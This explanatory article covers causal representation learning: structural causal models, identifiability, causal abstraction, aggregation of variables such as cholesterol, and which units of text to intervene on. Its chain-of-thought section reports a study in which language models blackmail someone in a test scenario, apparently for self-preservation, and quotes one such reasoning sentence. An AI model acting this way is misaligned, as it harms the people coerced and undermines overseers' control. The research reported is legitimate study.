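# Mapping raw data to causal variables: how causal representation learning works in deep networks and where it fails

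## What it means to map raw data to causal variables

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to work backward from raw data to the variables that produced them. The data may be images, text, video or sensor readings. The variables are quantities such as an object's position or a text's tone, which the data record only indirectly. The field draws on causal inference, which studies how changing one part of a system affects the rest, and on deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks to turn large inputs into short lists of numbers.

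A camera above a table films ball A rolling into ball B, which is at rest. What happens on the table depends on where the balls are, how fast they move and how heavy they are, but the camera records only brightness values. A colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels holds 921,600 of them, and one second of film at 30 frames per second holds about 27.6 million. None of these numbers is a mass or a speed. Mapping the film to causal variables means finding a function that takes in the 27.6 million numbers and returns the few that describe the balls' positions, speeds and masses.

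### A causal model of two balls

A causal variable is a quantity that somebody can set, and setting it changes other quantities in a definite way. A structural causal model is a set of such variables, each a function of its direct causes and a noise term. In *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) write this as X := f(PA, U) for each variable X. PA stands for the direct causes of X (its "parents" in the causal graph), U is the noise term, which covers everything else that affects X, and f is the mechanism that determines X from PA and U.

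For the balls, let M be the mass of A, m the mass of B, v the speed of A before the collision and w the speed of B just after it. If the balls meet head-on and lose no energy, then

w := 2Mv / (M + m) + u,

where the noise u covers dust, spin and the like. With M = 200 grams, m = 100 grams and v = 30 centimetres a second, ball B leaves at 40 centimetres a second, give or take u.

The sign := shows that the structural equation has a causal direction. Swapping B for a 400-gram ball changes w to 20 centimetres a second, but stopping B with a finger after the collision changes w to 0 and leaves both masses the same. Ordinary algebra ignores this direction. If we leave out the noise, we can solve the equation for the mass of B, which gives m = M(2v/w − 1). This formula works for calculating m from a film, but it doesn't describe what causes what. When the finger stops B, the formula gives an infinite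 mass.

Swapping the ball and grabbing it are both interventions. An intervention sets a variable, or replaces the mechanism that produces it, and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Holding ball B with a finger is a hard intervention because w then depends only on the finger. Sticking a lump of putty to B is a soft intervention because it changes the collision law, but a faster A still makes B move faster.

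Schölkopf and von Kügelgen define X as having a causal effect on Y if there are two values of X such that setting X to one gives Y a different distribution from setting X to the other. They illustrate this with two genes that have the same strong correlation with a trait. Gene A causes the trait, while gene B only shares a common cause with it, so knocking out A weakens the trait but knocking out B has no effect. A biologist could not predict this difference from the correlations alone, because they are equal.

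### From causes to pixels, and back

The masses and speeds in the film are latent variables, meaning that nobody recorded them and one has to infer them from the observations. The camera, the lamp and the laws of optics together make up the mixing function g, which turns the latent variables z into an observation x:

x = g(z).

von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, give the standard modern form of this set-up: a structural causal model that nobody observes, a deterministic mixing function on top of it, and far fewer latent variables than pixels. They also assume that one can undo g. For that it must be injective, which means that it never gives the same observation for two different settings of the variables.

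Whether g is injective depends on what counts as one observation. If x is a single frame, g is not injective, because a sharp still of a fast ball looks just like a still of a slow one. Two frames fix the speeds but not the masses, which have no visible effect until the balls touch. In *CoPhy* (2019), a set of simulated scenes for predicting the outcome of changes to a physical system, no single time step determines the masses and friction coefficients. *Filtered-CoPhy* (2022), a later benchmark, requires that such quantities be retrievable from the whole trajectory for an experiment to be well posed. A stable tower of cubes can fail this condition, because it may stand in the same way whatever the cubes weigh.

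Even a film of the whole collision isn't enough to determine the masses in grams. Dividing the collision equation by v and leaving out the noise gives w/v = 2/(1 + m/M), in which the two masses appear only as a ratio. Balls of 200 and 100 grams therefore produce the same film as balls of 400 and 200 grams. An engineer who wants the masses in grams has to weigh the balls, or else use the ratio as the variable.

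The encoder is the learned function that maps x back to an estimate of z. If g is injective, a perfect encoder exists, at least for the films that the table and camera can produce. Given any other film, the encoder will still output ball speeds, even if the film contains no balls. The learned variables don't need names or particular units, so the encoder can put the speed of A in its third coordinate, in miles per hour. A representation is entangled if one coordinate mixes several causal variables, as when one coordinate holds v + w and another holds v − w. These two numbers preserve all the information in the speeds, and a second network could redraw the film from them without error. But anyone who adjusts the first coordinate to speed up ball A will speed up ball B as well.

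A subtler error is possible, in which an encoder stores the noise u instead of w, the speed of ball B. No information is lost, because w can be computed from u, v and the masses, and the stored coordinates are independent of one another. Von Kügelgen and colleagues raise this possibility in general form and answer that causal variables are the ones on which interventions are defined. Someone can set the speed of ball B with a finger but cannot set u, which stands for everything about the collision that the model left out.

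### Why the variables usually come free

Most causal analysis starts from variables that someone has already chosen, so it doesn't require mapping raw data to causal variables. An epidemiologist starts from a table with columns for smoking, age and blood pressure, and an economist from one with columns for wages and schooling. Whoever decided what to measure did a good part of the causal thinking before the analysis began. The analyst then uses causal methods to work out which columns affect which. These methods need variables to start with because each arrow in a causal graph connects two variables.

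Pixels make poor variables for a causal graph. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a finger that moves and makes a cube fall. Very little changes if the scene is described in terms of the finger and the cube, but a great deal changes in the pixels, and a change of lighting may alter every pixel in the frame. The paper connects this to its sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that small changes in the world usually affect only a few mechanisms when the world is described in the right variables. Pixels are also the wrong thing to intervene on, because editing an image does not change the objects in the scene. For example, painting a red dot onto a frame does not put a ball on the table.

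"Toward Causal Representation Learning" (2021) is the usual reference for this problem. It observes that most work on causality takes the variables as given, and it describes "the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations" as a central task for AI. It cautions that full recovery of the causal system may often be an unreasonable goal, and that a network might have to recover only some variables that support the causal statements a particular task needs. It also points out how hard it is to say when a coarse description, such as "ball" for a great many atoms, has a causal model at all. The theory of causal abstraction addresses that question.

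### Good predictions from the wrong variables

A trained network turns each input, or part of an input, into a vector of numbers called an embedding. A network can predict well without its embeddings being made of causal variables, so we can't rely on training a very good predictor and reading the variables off its embeddings.

It does not have to. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, write the training objective of both kinds of representation learning as a sum of two terms. One is a task loss, such as the error in predicting the next frame. The other is a constraint on the form of the representation. Ordinary training uses the task loss, perhaps with some generic preference for short or sparse codes, while causal representation learning adds a constraint that comes from causal structure. With the task loss alone, v + w and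 v − w are as good as v and w. (The constraint is no cure-all either. In their experiments its value depended heavily on the task that accompanied it.)

In the clearest demonstration, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. In Newton's mechanics, the state behind each orbit consists of masses, relative velocities and relative positions, and the force on a planet is a simple function of that state. So the researchers trained the network further to predict forces, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Five different samples of solar systems produced five different laws, all of them nonsensical,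 including one that contained a mass but no distance. The same search recovered Newton's law when they applied it to a comparison model that received the true state as input.

That particular set-up was partly to blame. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that splitting each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens had left the network with a poor map of space. They used continuous coordinates instead, added noise during training to stop errors from building up, and then varied how many past positions the network received. With only two, a linear formula could recover the force on the planet almost perfectly from the network's internal activity (R² about 0.999). With a hundred, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, and the shape of the ellipse became almost perfectly recoverable instead. The second network, which fitted ellipses, predicted better.

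Picking the model with the lowest error is therefore not a reliable way to find causal variables. Both networks learned something true about orbits, but they should perform differently under intervention. If the planet is knocked sideways, most of its last hundred positions will at first belong to the ellipse it has left, while the force will still depend on where it is now. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in unfamiliar conditions for this sort of reason, but they did not test it.

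*Motion Without State* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine video generators a first frame showing a ball on a track and compared the resulting videos with a physics simulator. A ball that starts from rest cannot roll over a barrier higher than its starting point, but the generated balls rolled over 43 of 49 such barriers when the prompt said only that the ball moves along the track under gravity. The bounces also did not follow one collision law. For six models, the researchers could fit a law to bounces off a single deflector, but that law improved predictions of bounces in a scene with three deflectors for only one of the six. In a structural causal model, a mechanism is the same function every time it operates, and these videos show no such function.

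We cannot tell from the films whether height and speed are present in the generators' embeddings but have no influence on the picture.

### Causes in the world and causes in the network

Much of the literature conflates two questions. The first is whether a representation recovers the real-world causes of the data. The second is which variables inside a trained network cause its output.

Suppose an engineer trains a network to predict, from the first second of film, whether ball B will roll off the far edge of the table. In the training films, the heavy balls happen to be red. The network may learn to depend on redness, which makes colour a cause of its output even though colour has no effect on the collision. B's mass may also be readable from the embedding without the prediction using it. To test whether the representation tracks mass, the engineer can swap the balls on the table and compare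 the representation with their masses. To test whether the prediction uses mass, the engineer can change the numbers inside the network and observe the prediction.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily claims about the second question can go beyond the evidence. Its running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a simple classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activity, refusal is decodable there, but this doesn't establish that the layer produces refusal. As in the gene B example, there might be a common cause, here another concept encoded in an earlier layer that affects both the activity and the refusal. Overwriting the activity and seeing refusals change is stronger evidence, but it only establishes an effect under the conditions tested, not that this is the one mechanism responsible.

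The two questions are easy to confuse because the same mathematics can apply to both. Joshi and colleagues reasonably adapt the mathematics of the first question to the second, with a network's activity in place of pixels and human concepts in place of masses and speeds. We can check a recovered mass by weighing the ball, but we have no list of a language model's true concepts to compare against, so Joshi and colleagues ask what the available interventions can distinguish. A method that answers one question well may not help with the other, so a claim that a representation "is causal" is hard to assess without knowing which question it addresses.

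### The order of work

The work goes in roughly the same order for either question. First, one chooses the variables (mass or mass ratio, for example) and the unit of analysis, which is the piece of data that counts as one variable (a ball or a pixel, a frame or a collision). Then one checks whether the data can determine those variables, since without further assumptions or interventions, infinitely many representations may fit the same observations equally well. It makes sense to train an encoder, or to look for the variables in a pretrained network's embeddings, only after this check. The last step is testing, which requires interventions because predictions alone did not distinguish the ellipse-fitter from the physicist.

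People often start with training because networks and films are easy to get, so they discover problems with the data late. If the two balls never touch in any of the films, the films contain no information about their masses, and no encoder can recover them.

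## Deciding what counts as a causal variable

An engineer who cannot recover the masses of two balls from a film can still recover their ratio, M/m. Whether the ratio is enough depends on what the engineer wants to predict. It works as well as the two masses for predicting how fast ball B leaves the collision. It is not enough for predicting what happens if a ball then hits a wine glass at the edge of the table. A 200-gram ball hits the glass harder than a 100-gram ball at the same speed, so setting the ratio to 2 has no definite effect on the glass until someone specifies the balls.

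Most variables that people compute from raw data are summaries, meaning functions that give many detailed states the same value. A summary can serve as a cause of an outcome if bringing about any of the detailed states that share a value has the same effect on that outcome. When there is noise, "the same effect" means the same probability distribution over outcomes. Whether a summary is valid depends on the outcome, so it can be valid for speeds but invalid for broken glass.

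### One total, many effects

Total cholesterol is the standard example of a summary that fails as a causal variable. Spirtes and Scheines used it in 2004, and Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues repeat it in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). The total is mainly the sum of two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL. According to the medical consensus they cite, LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. Researchers once treated the total as the cause and put patients on diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that a higher total increased heart disease, and others found the opposite.

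Suppose, using invented numbers, that each unit of LDL adds 0.02 to a patient's risk score and each unit of HDL subtracts 0.01. A diet that raises total cholesterol by 30 through LDL alone changes the score by 30 × 0.02 = +0.6. A diet that raises it by 30 through HDL alone changes the score by −0.3. A diet that adds 10 units of LDL and 20 of HDL leaves the score unchanged. "Raise total cholesterol by 30" is an ambiguous intervention because people can carry it out in several ways, with different results. Recruiting more patients doesn't help, because two large trials with different diets will get different answers, each correct for its own diet.

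*Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) traces the ambiguity to the equations. Total cholesterol equals the sum of its parts by definition, just as a temperature in Fahrenheit follows from the one in Celsius, so nobody can change the total without changing at least one part. The paper includes VLDL as a third part, alongside LDL and HDL. If someone raises the total while keeping the equations for all three parts, the equations have no solution. Disconnecting the equation for LDL gives exactly one solution, in which LDL makes up the whole difference. Disconnecting the equation for HDL instead gives a different solution. An intervention on the total is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which part will change to match it.

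Total cholesterol and heart disease are correlated, so a causal graph with only these two variables needs an arrow between them. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that neither direction of the arrow gives a valid model of interventions on LDL and HDL, and that perhaps no graph over just total cholesterol and heart disease is adequate. It also warns that a graph can be identifiable from data without being valid for interventions.

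Social scientists face the same problem when they estimate effects with instrumental variables, which are outside influences on a treatment, such as a change in the school-leaving age. The treatment is often an aggregate. An extra year of schooling, for instance, may be a year of algebra or carpentry. According to *Lost in Aggregation* (2026), it is highly plausible that many such studies violate "treatment variation invariance", roughly the assumption that the aggregate's make-up does not matter.

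Sums and averages do work in some cases. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that in a linear model, the average of the causes and the average of the effects are valid causal variables if every detailed cause has the same total effect. For example, suppose each unit of W₁ raises Z₁ by 3 and Z₂ by 1, while each unit of W₂ raises only Z₂, by 4. A unit of either cause then adds 4 to the sum of the Zs, so raising the average of the Ws by 1 always raises the average of the Zs by 4, regardless of how much of the increase comes from W₁ or W₂. Total cholesterol fails this condition because LDL contributes +0.02 and HDL −0.01.

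### Grouping images by what they do

So far the summary came first and the test second. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, go the other way and use the condition to construct the variable. They consider an image I and a behaviour T of whoever or whatever sees it, such as whether a neuron fires. Two images i and j belong to the same causal class if

P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)),

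where man(I = i) means that someone replaces the image with i and changes nothing else. The "visual cause" of T is the variable whose value is the image's causal class. Editing pixels was the wrong intervention for the colliding balls, but it is the right one here, because the outcome is the reaction of a viewer to the image.

The same method groups images differently without the intervention. Two images belong to the same observational class if P(T | I = i) = P(T | I = j), which means only that the behaviour is equally likely given either image.

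Chalupka and colleagues illustrate the difference with two hidden coins. If the first lands heads, the image contains a vertical bar, and if the second lands heads, it contains a horizontal bar. The behaviour is more likely when the image contains a horizontal bar. It is also more likely when the first coin lands heads, but that coin affects the behaviour directly, not through the image. For example, the behaviour might have a base probability of 0.1, with the horizontal bar adding 0.3 and heads on the first coin adding 0.5.

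| Image | Probability of the behaviour when the image occurs naturally | Probability when an experimenter shows the image |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Both bars | 0.90 | 0.65 |

The first coin lands heads half the time whatever image the experimenter shows, so it adds 0.25 to every row of the last column. There are four observational classes but only two causal ones. For a network trained to predict the behaviour, the vertical bar would be more informative than the horizontal one, yet drawing a vertical bar on an image has no effect on the behaviour.

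Chalupka and colleagues prove that in almost all cases each causal class is made up of whole observational classes. One can therefore find the observational classes with an ordinary classifier and run one experiment per class instead of one per image. The exceptions are coincidences. If the horizontal bar and the first coin each added 0.4, an image with only a horizontal bar and an image with only a vertical bar would both predict the behaviour with probability 0.5. They would share an observational class but have different effects, so a single experiment would mislabel some of the images. With limited data, a near-coincidence could probably cause the same error.

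In a simulation of the bars, the researchers trained a network on labels obtained in this way, then used it to make image edits meant to switch the behaviour on or off. About 40% of the edits failed at first, and about 6% failed after twenty rounds of testing the edits and retraining on the results. The theorem made many experiments unnecessary, but the network still needed interventions to learn which pixels mattered.

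The method assumes that someone can choose which images to show and record the response, and that the behaviour comes after the image and does not appear in it. The resulting classes are specific to one behaviour. For example, a barometer's needle doesn't cause the weather, but seeing it may cause someone to pack an umbrella. If an image has several high-level variables, setting one means changing the pixels without changing the others, which may be impossible when the variables depend on the same pixels.

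### When a simple model matches a detailed one

A causal class concerns one cause and one outcome, while most causal models have many variables with arrows between them. For whole models, Rubenstein and colleagues introduced the notion of an exact transformation. Call the detailed model L and the simple one H. A function τ turns each complete state of L into a state of H, and a function ω turns each intervention on L into an intervention on H. Write L^I for the model L after intervention I, and Solve(·) for the state that satisfies all of a model's equations. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention I on the list of allowed ones,

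τ(Solve(L^I)) = Solve(H^ω(I)).

On the left side, we intervene on the detailed model, work out what happens and then summarise the result. On the right side, we first translate the intervention into the simple model, then work out the result using that model alone. The equation uses the form that *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives for models without randomness. The original version compares probability distributions.

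In the cholesterol example, let L have LDL = 100, HDL = 50 and a risk score of 0.02 × 100 − 0.01 × 50 = 1.5. τ keeps only the total and the score, (150, 1.5). Raising LDL to 130 gives (180, 2.1), and raising HDL to 80 gives (180, 1.2). Both interventions set the total to 180, so ω must map both to the same intervention on H. But H gives only one score for a total of 180, so no H satisfies the equation.

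Total cholesterol does work as a causal variable for a doctor whose only possible intervention is a drug that acts on LDL alone. With HDL fixed at 50, the model "score = 0.02 × total − 1.5" always gives the right answer, including 2.1 for a total of 180. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that their own examples of exact transformations would stop being exact if one allowed more interventions. So whoever builds a mapping should list the allowed interventions before choosing the variables.

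They also put two conditions on ω. Every intervention on H must correspond to at least one on L, since otherwise H would contain settings that nobody can bring about. And ω must preserve order, so if one can carry out a larger intervention on L by adding a step to a smaller one, the same must be true of their counterparts in H. Suppose X₁ equals 1, X₂ varies, and H contains only their sum. Setting X₂ to 0 fixes the sum at 1, and setting X₁ to 0 as well fixes it at 0. This breaks the order condition because the second step adds to the first in L but replaces the value set by the first in H.

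### Giving each variable its own parts

An exact transformation allows τ to mix the detailed variables in any way. Constructive abstraction is stricter. Each high-level variable X has its own set of low-level variables, Π_X, which overlaps with no other variable's set, and a function π_X computes the value of X from that set alone:

τ(v) = (π_X(v restricted to Π_X), for each X).

Intervening on X means setting all the variables in Π_X, and the equation for exact transformations must still hold. Geiger and colleagues show that any constructive abstraction can be broken down into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. For example, a model of two balls, A and B, could be a constructive abstraction of a model of their atoms. The atoms of each ball would form a separate set, and the ball's position would be the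 average position of the atoms in its set.

In many learned representations, different variables depend on overlapping sets of low-level variables. For example, if an encoder stores the sum of two speeds in one coordinate and their difference in another, both coordinates depend on both speeds. Concepts in neural networks also often share units. Geiger and colleagues handle this overlap by allowing interventions that modify a mechanism instead of replacing it. In one of their examples, the intervention fixes a single digit of a number and leaves the other digits unchanged.

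Such operations have to behave like settings of variables, which means following two rules. If two operations target different variables, their order doesn't matter, and if they target the same variable, the later one overrides the earlier. Fixing digits follows both rules, but flipping a switch doesn't, because a second flip restores the original state instead of repeating the effect of the first. The rules make it possible to treat a quantity spread over many units as a variable, which alignment maps rely on ("Testing by intervention whether a network uses a variable"). However, the rules don't single out the natural variables, because the entangled coordinates also satisfy them. For example, one can set the sum of two speeds while holding their difference fixed.

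Lorenz and Tull (2026) point out in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that there is no agreement on which of these definitions suits which problem. How much one can check depends mostly on what L is. If L is a trained network, an engineer has all its mechanisms and can compute both sides of the equation for any chosen intervention. If L is a patient's metabolism or the atoms in a table, usually nobody has the detailed model, so one has to assume that the equation holds.

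### Summaries that lose something that matters

Two detailed values may share a summary value only if they have the same downstream effects. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) call this basic requirement the abstract invariance condition in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, and note that people usually take it for granted and can rarely verify it. An encoder that compresses millions of pixel values into a few dozen numbers can easily violate the condition by discarding information that matters downstream.

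Xia and Bareinboim handle this by keeping the lossy summary and treating the lost detail as noise. In their example, two insurance companies sell three plans. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. Claims succeed with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3 but only 0.1 under plan 2. An analyst who records only "cheap" or "expensive" merges plans 1 and 2, so "give the customer a cheap plan" is ambiguous. Xia and Bareinboim interpret it as a random draw from the cheap plans, weighted by how often the customer's company already sells each one. The first company sells plan 1 four times as often as plan 2, so a cheap plan there leads to a successful claim with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The second company has the opposite proportions, so the probability there is 0.26.

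The summary also changes the causal graph. In the detailed model, the company affects the claim only through the plan. Once the analyst merges the cheap plans, the company carries information about which cheap plan the customer has, so the graph needs an extra arrow from company to claim. Without it, the graph would imply that 0.74 and 0.26 are equal. Xia and Bareinboim give rules for adding such connections, and prove that the enlarged graph describes all the constraints on the summary variables. For example, if a lossy variable causes two others, the analyst must add a hidden common cause between those two. The standard methods of causal inference then apply to the enlarged graph.

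This approach assumes that the old proportions still hold after the intervention. If the first company stops selling plan 1, the effect of a cheap plan there drops from 0.74 to 0.1, although neither plan has changed. The 0.74 may be all a regulator needs, but it measures the effect of handing out cheap plans in particular proportions rather than the effect of cheapness itself.

Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, work out when a lossy summary needs no such repair. For a chain A → B → C, merging values of B generally preserves the chain if the merged values have the same effect on C, or if their proportions within each group don't depend on A. The insurance example meets neither condition. If the two companies sold the cheap plans in the same proportions, the analyst could merge those plans without changing the graph, even though one plan is far worse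 than the other.

### Confounding that comes from adding up

Two variables are confounded if a common cause makes their observed association differ from the effect of an intervention. Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024) show in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* that aggregation alone can turn an unconfounded relation into a confounded one, or vice versa.

The cholesterol numbers can illustrate both. Suppose LDL and HDL vary independently and equally widely across the population, and no hidden factor affects both the risk score and either kind of cholesterol. People whose total is 30 above average then have, on average, 15 extra units of each kind, so their scores are higher by an average of 15 × 0.02 − 15 × 0.01 = 0.15. If a doctor raises the total by 30 through LDL alone, the score rises by 0.6. An analyst who saw only the totals would suspect a hidden common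 cause, even though there is none. If the doctor raised both kinds by 15, the two differences in score would match.

For the reverse case, suppose smoking raises both LDL and the risk score, by enough that people with 30 extra units of total cholesterol have scores 0.6 higher. Raising total cholesterol by 30 units through LDL alone would also raise the score by 0.6, so the relation between total cholesterol and the score looks unconfounded even though smoking confounds it.

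When observational and experimental results for total cholesterol disagree, the reason may be a hidden cause or the fact that the total combines LDL and HDL. Researchers can't tell which from the totals alone, but they can by measuring LDL and HDL separately. This is harder with a learned representation, because the engineer may not know which components the encoder has added together.

### Effects on events

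Park and Zhou (2025), in *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces*, avoid the problem of finding a valid summary by defining effects on events. An event is a set of possible outcomes, such as all the texts that are about politics. For any group U of raw variables, K_U(ω, A) is the probability of event A after someone forces those variables to take the values they have in ω. The intervention has an effect on A if

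K_U(ω, A) ≠ P(A),

where P(A) is the probability of A when nobody intervenes. In their travel example, a traveller ends up with a bill of 1,000 Swiss francs with probability 0.00625. If someone makes the traveller buy insurance, the probability is 0, and if someone prevents it, the probability is 0.015. Both interventions have an effect on the event.

For a language model, the raw variables are tokens, the short pieces of text that the model reads and writes, and the event could be "the text is about politics". We can ask whether a particular prompt makes political text more likely than usual without building a high-level model that has a "topic" variable.

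The answer depends on which prompts count as "usual." Political output is rare across all prompts, so asking for a progressive tone makes progressive political text much more likely but barely changes the probability of conservative text, which was already close to zero. Among prompts that already ask for political text, the same request makes conservative text much less likely.

Park and Zhou take the probabilities K_U as given and don't address how to estimate them from data. For a language model, they can be estimated by running the same prompt many times and counting the outcomes. Most other systems require either experiments or the usual assumptions of causal inference. Someone also has to decide which texts are about politics, and that decision is itself a two-valued summary of the text. But as long as the event is used only as the outcome, the texts in it don't need to have anything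 else in common.

The same ambiguity arises when the event is the cause. Park and Zhou define a set of interventions as having an effect if at least one of its members does. "Total cholesterol is 180" therefore has an effect on heart disease, but the average size of that effect depends on how often each combination of LDL and HDL occurs. Similarly, a researcher can measure whether a prompt leads to political text without assuming that all political texts are alike, but to measure how political text affects readers, they must specify which texts those readers will read.

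## Choosing the unit for text

A researcher can treat a complaint to a bank as one variable or divide it into several hundred. Suppose the researcher wants to know what makes the bank reply within 15 days. The cause might be a word, a sentence, the whole letter or its tone, and each requires a different intervention. Small units are easy to change, but their effects often depend on the words around them. Larger units include that context, but the same unit rarely appears twice.

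### Tokens

Intervening on a token means deleting, inserting or replacing it while leaving the rest of the text unchanged. This is useful for studying what a particular language model's output depends on, because anyone with access to the model can rerun it on the edited text.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, ran this experiment using yes-or-no questions about cause and effect generated by a program called CLadder. They gave each question 100 times to gpt-5.2, an OpenAI model since superseded, then gave it each version with one token removed 100 times. The model answered one question correctly every time, but its accuracy fell to about zero when they deleted "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question, the model was right only 8% of the time, and deleting any one of many tokens raised its accuracy to nearly 100%.

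None of these deletions would trouble a human reader. Deleting information that a human would need had much less effect. Each question describes which variables cause which, and formal causal reasoning cannot reach an answer without that description. Removing it and the background conditions lowered the accuracy of five leading models by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models had most likely learned superficial patterns in how the program words its questions.

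So "hard" was a cause of the model's answer, but only in that question. The experiment is good evidence that the model wasn't reasoning from the causal description. It doesn't show how the word affects answers in general, and an average of its effect over many questions wouldn't describe its effect in any one of them.

A token can also be only part of a word. A tokenizer might split "unhelpful" into "un" and "helpful", so deleting "un" would turn a complaint about the staff into praise. The same token may begin "unpaid" and "unusual", so the average effect of deleting it across many complaints mixes unrelated changes. Changing how helpful the letter makes the staff sound requires editing the whole word.

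Most language models compute each token's embedding from that token and the ones before it. In "not good", the embedding at "not" therefore cannot represent the tone of the phrase, which can first appear in the embedding at "good". Similarly, when a word is split into several tokens, the meaning of the whole word can first appear in the embedding at the last one. An engineer who expects each embedding to hold the meaning of its own token will look for these meanings in the wrong embeddings.

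### Words and phrases

An intervention on a word swaps the whole word, however many tokens it takes up. Words are the right unit for questions about vocabulary, such as whether "affordable" sells more shoes than "cheap". The answer is clear as long as the swap does roughly the same thing in every sentence, and negation is the simplest case in which it does not. Score "good" as +1 and "bad" as −1, and let "not" reverse them:

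| | Without "not" | With "not" | Effect of adding "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| bad | −1 | +1 | +2 |

If "good" and "bad" are equally common, the average effect of adding "not" is (−2 + 2)/2 = 0, although adding it reverses every phrase. Swapping "bad" for "good" raises the score by 2 when there is no "not" and lowers it by 2 when there is, so if "not" appears half the time, this average is also 0. Analyzing one word at a time would suggest that neither word matters, even though the two together completely determine the score. Collecting more text wouldn't change this result, because 0 is the correct average in both cases.

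The average effect of "not" also depends on the texts. If four phrases in five contain "good", the average is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 2 = −1.2, and "not" looks like a mildly negative word. If most phrases contained "bad" instead, it would look positive.

Treating the phrase as one variable with four values solves this. Replacing "not good" with "good" then adds 2 every time. Another option is to keep the words separate and model their interaction as score = w × n, where w is +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and n is −1 if "not" is present and +1 otherwise. The choice makes little difference for two words, but real sentences contain "hardly", "I wouldn't say" and sarcasm, and there are soon too many interactions to write down.

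A researcher can test whether a unit is big enough by making the same change in several contexts and comparing the effects. If the effects differ in sign, the unit needs to include whatever part of the context reversed them. But larger units appear less often in data. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a million two-word phrases and a billion three-word ones, most of which will never appear in any dataset.

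### Sentences in a model's written reasoning

A sentence is a reasonable compromise, since it usually contains any negation that applies to it and can be replaced without rewriting everything else. Researchers have studied sentence effects most closely in chains of thought, the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. They replace one sentence and let the model continue from there. This intervention suits questions about which steps led to the answer.

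Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, chose sentences because single tokens are less coherent and paragraphs tend to run several steps together. For each sentence S in a chain of thought, they had the model continue 100 times from just after S and 100 times from just before it. From the second set they kept the runs in which the model wrote something with a different meaning in place of S, because a paraphrase would have changed nothing. The importance of S is then

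D[ p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S kept) ],

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

In one of their problems, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first tended to answer 5 × 4 = 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110, so the correct answer is 19. In its thirteenth sentence, the model proposed converting the number to decimal and then to binary, and its chance of a correct answer rose sharply. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, misses this sentence's importance because the model has not yet done the conversion.

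Across their data, forced answers again made calculations look most important, while resampling gave more weight to sentences that make a plan or backtrack. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that an earlier plan may largely determine the calculations before the model writes them. Their main analysis covers only 20 chains of thought from one model on ten maths problems, and they describe the work as preliminary.

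Replacing a sentence doesn't always remove what it said, because the model may say it again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until nothing similar appeared in the rest of the text. They applied this to four models in a scenario where the models blackmail someone, apparently to preserve themselves. All kinds of sentence seemed about equally important by the earlier measure, but planning sentences stood out by the stricter one. The stricter measure also showed that sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect on whether the model went on to blackmail, though many readers would have taken them as the motive.

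The effect of replacing a sentence also depends on where the replacement comes from. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail that were handwritten or taken from other chains of thought, the effects were close to zero. When they instead used sentences with the same intended meaning that the model had generated at that point, blackmail fell by up to 100% for some kinds of sentence. So if a handwritten edit changes nothing, that is only weak evidence that the sentence's content doesn't matter.

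Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compare a step with the model's average continuation instead of with a step that means something else. They call the difference the step's advantage:

advantage = P(answer | text so far + step) − P(answer | text so far).

The two comparisons can disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes a step 95% of the time and reaches its answer with probability 0.9 after writing it and 0.1 otherwise. Before the step, the probability of reaching the answer is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, so the step's advantage is only 0.04. Du and colleagues count a step as consequential if the absolute value of its advantage exceeds 0.1, so this one would not count, even though replacing it would lower the probability by 0.8. Advantage is suited to finding where a chain of thought changed course, and replacement to finding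 what the answer depends on.

Steps with large advantages were rare and hard to spot by reading. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, first in the problem set-up and later in the coordinates of a point. The first remark had no effect on the answer, but the second uncovered a sign error, which raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. "The model checks its work" is a poor causal variable because it combines two steps with very different effects. Language models asked to pick out the consequential steps did better than guessing from the base rate, but well below the best performance possible given the noise in the measurements.

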